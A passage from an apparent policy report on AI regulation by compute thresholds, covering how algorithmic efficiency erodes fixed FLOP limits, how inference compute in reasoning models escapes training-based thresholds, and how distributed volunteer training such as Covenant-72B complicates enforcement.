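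To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to divide its threshold by g every year. If the threshold started at 10²⁵ FLOP and g were 3, it would be about 4 × 10²² FLOP after five years. A training run of that size costs less than $60,000 at $2 an hour for an H100, so the law would cover many universities and small companies. The European Commission has some room to adjust because it can change the threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it.

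The Montreal Protocol did not have this problem. A tonne of CFC-11 did the same damage however cheaply a factory made it, so lower costs made cheating more attractive but did not weaken the ceiling. More efficient use also helped, since a refrigerator that leaked less needed less gas. With AI, a fixed ceiling on compute permits a more capable model every year. The treaty's weights for each gas could stay in force for decades, whereas an AI regulator would have to keep updating its estimate of g, which researchers don't yet know to within a factor of ten.

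#### Compute spent on answers

Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what a model can do. A reasoning model improves its answers by working for longer, which uses more inference compute (the computing power spent running a model after training). Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. On that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match a non-reasoning model trained with 10²⁶, but California's threshold would cover only the non-reasoning model.

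A model that takes less compute to train can cost more to use. The newer of the two Qwen models took a tenth of the compute to train but cost more to run on the same tests because it wrote much longer answers. MIRI's estimate excludes inference on the grounds that it is usually cheap compared with what a criminal could spend, citing a study in which each successful software exploit cost about $24. Shah replied that inference costs matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

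The cost of running models is also falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research on why the price of achieving a given test score has fallen. Cheaper hardware cut the price by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and better algorithms cut it by a factor of about 3 a year for open-weight models. A task that is too expensive for most attackers when a model can first do it may therefore soon become affordable to them.

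A law could also count inference compute, but the total depends on how much customers use the model and keeps growing after release, so the developer can't report it in advance. The developer of an open-weight model may never know the total. Cloud companies are better placed to notice a customer who uses an unusual amount of compute on one task.

### Training across many sites

Limits on compute are easiest to enforce if a large training run needs a large data centre. Normally the chips in a run share their results after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full exchange at 16 bits per parameter is 144 gigabytes, which would take 19 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. Newer methods make ordinary internet connections usable by letting each site work alone for many steps and then send only a small, compressed part of its changes.

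In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B, a model trained this way by volunteers who could join and leave freely, described it as the largest such run to date. It had 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a seventh of the compute DeepSeek used for V3 and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Even a run ten times as large by the end of 2026 would have used a hundredth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, which was more than a year old by then. If volunteer networks stayed at a thousandth of the leader's compute, the lag formula would put them about two and a half years behind at a g of 3.

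Large companies can also divide a training run between sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, but it owned all of them, so a regulator could have put its questions to one company. A volunteer network is harder to police, because each member can stay far below the American chip rule's threshold of about 750 H100s, and a regulator would first have to discover that the members were working on the same model.
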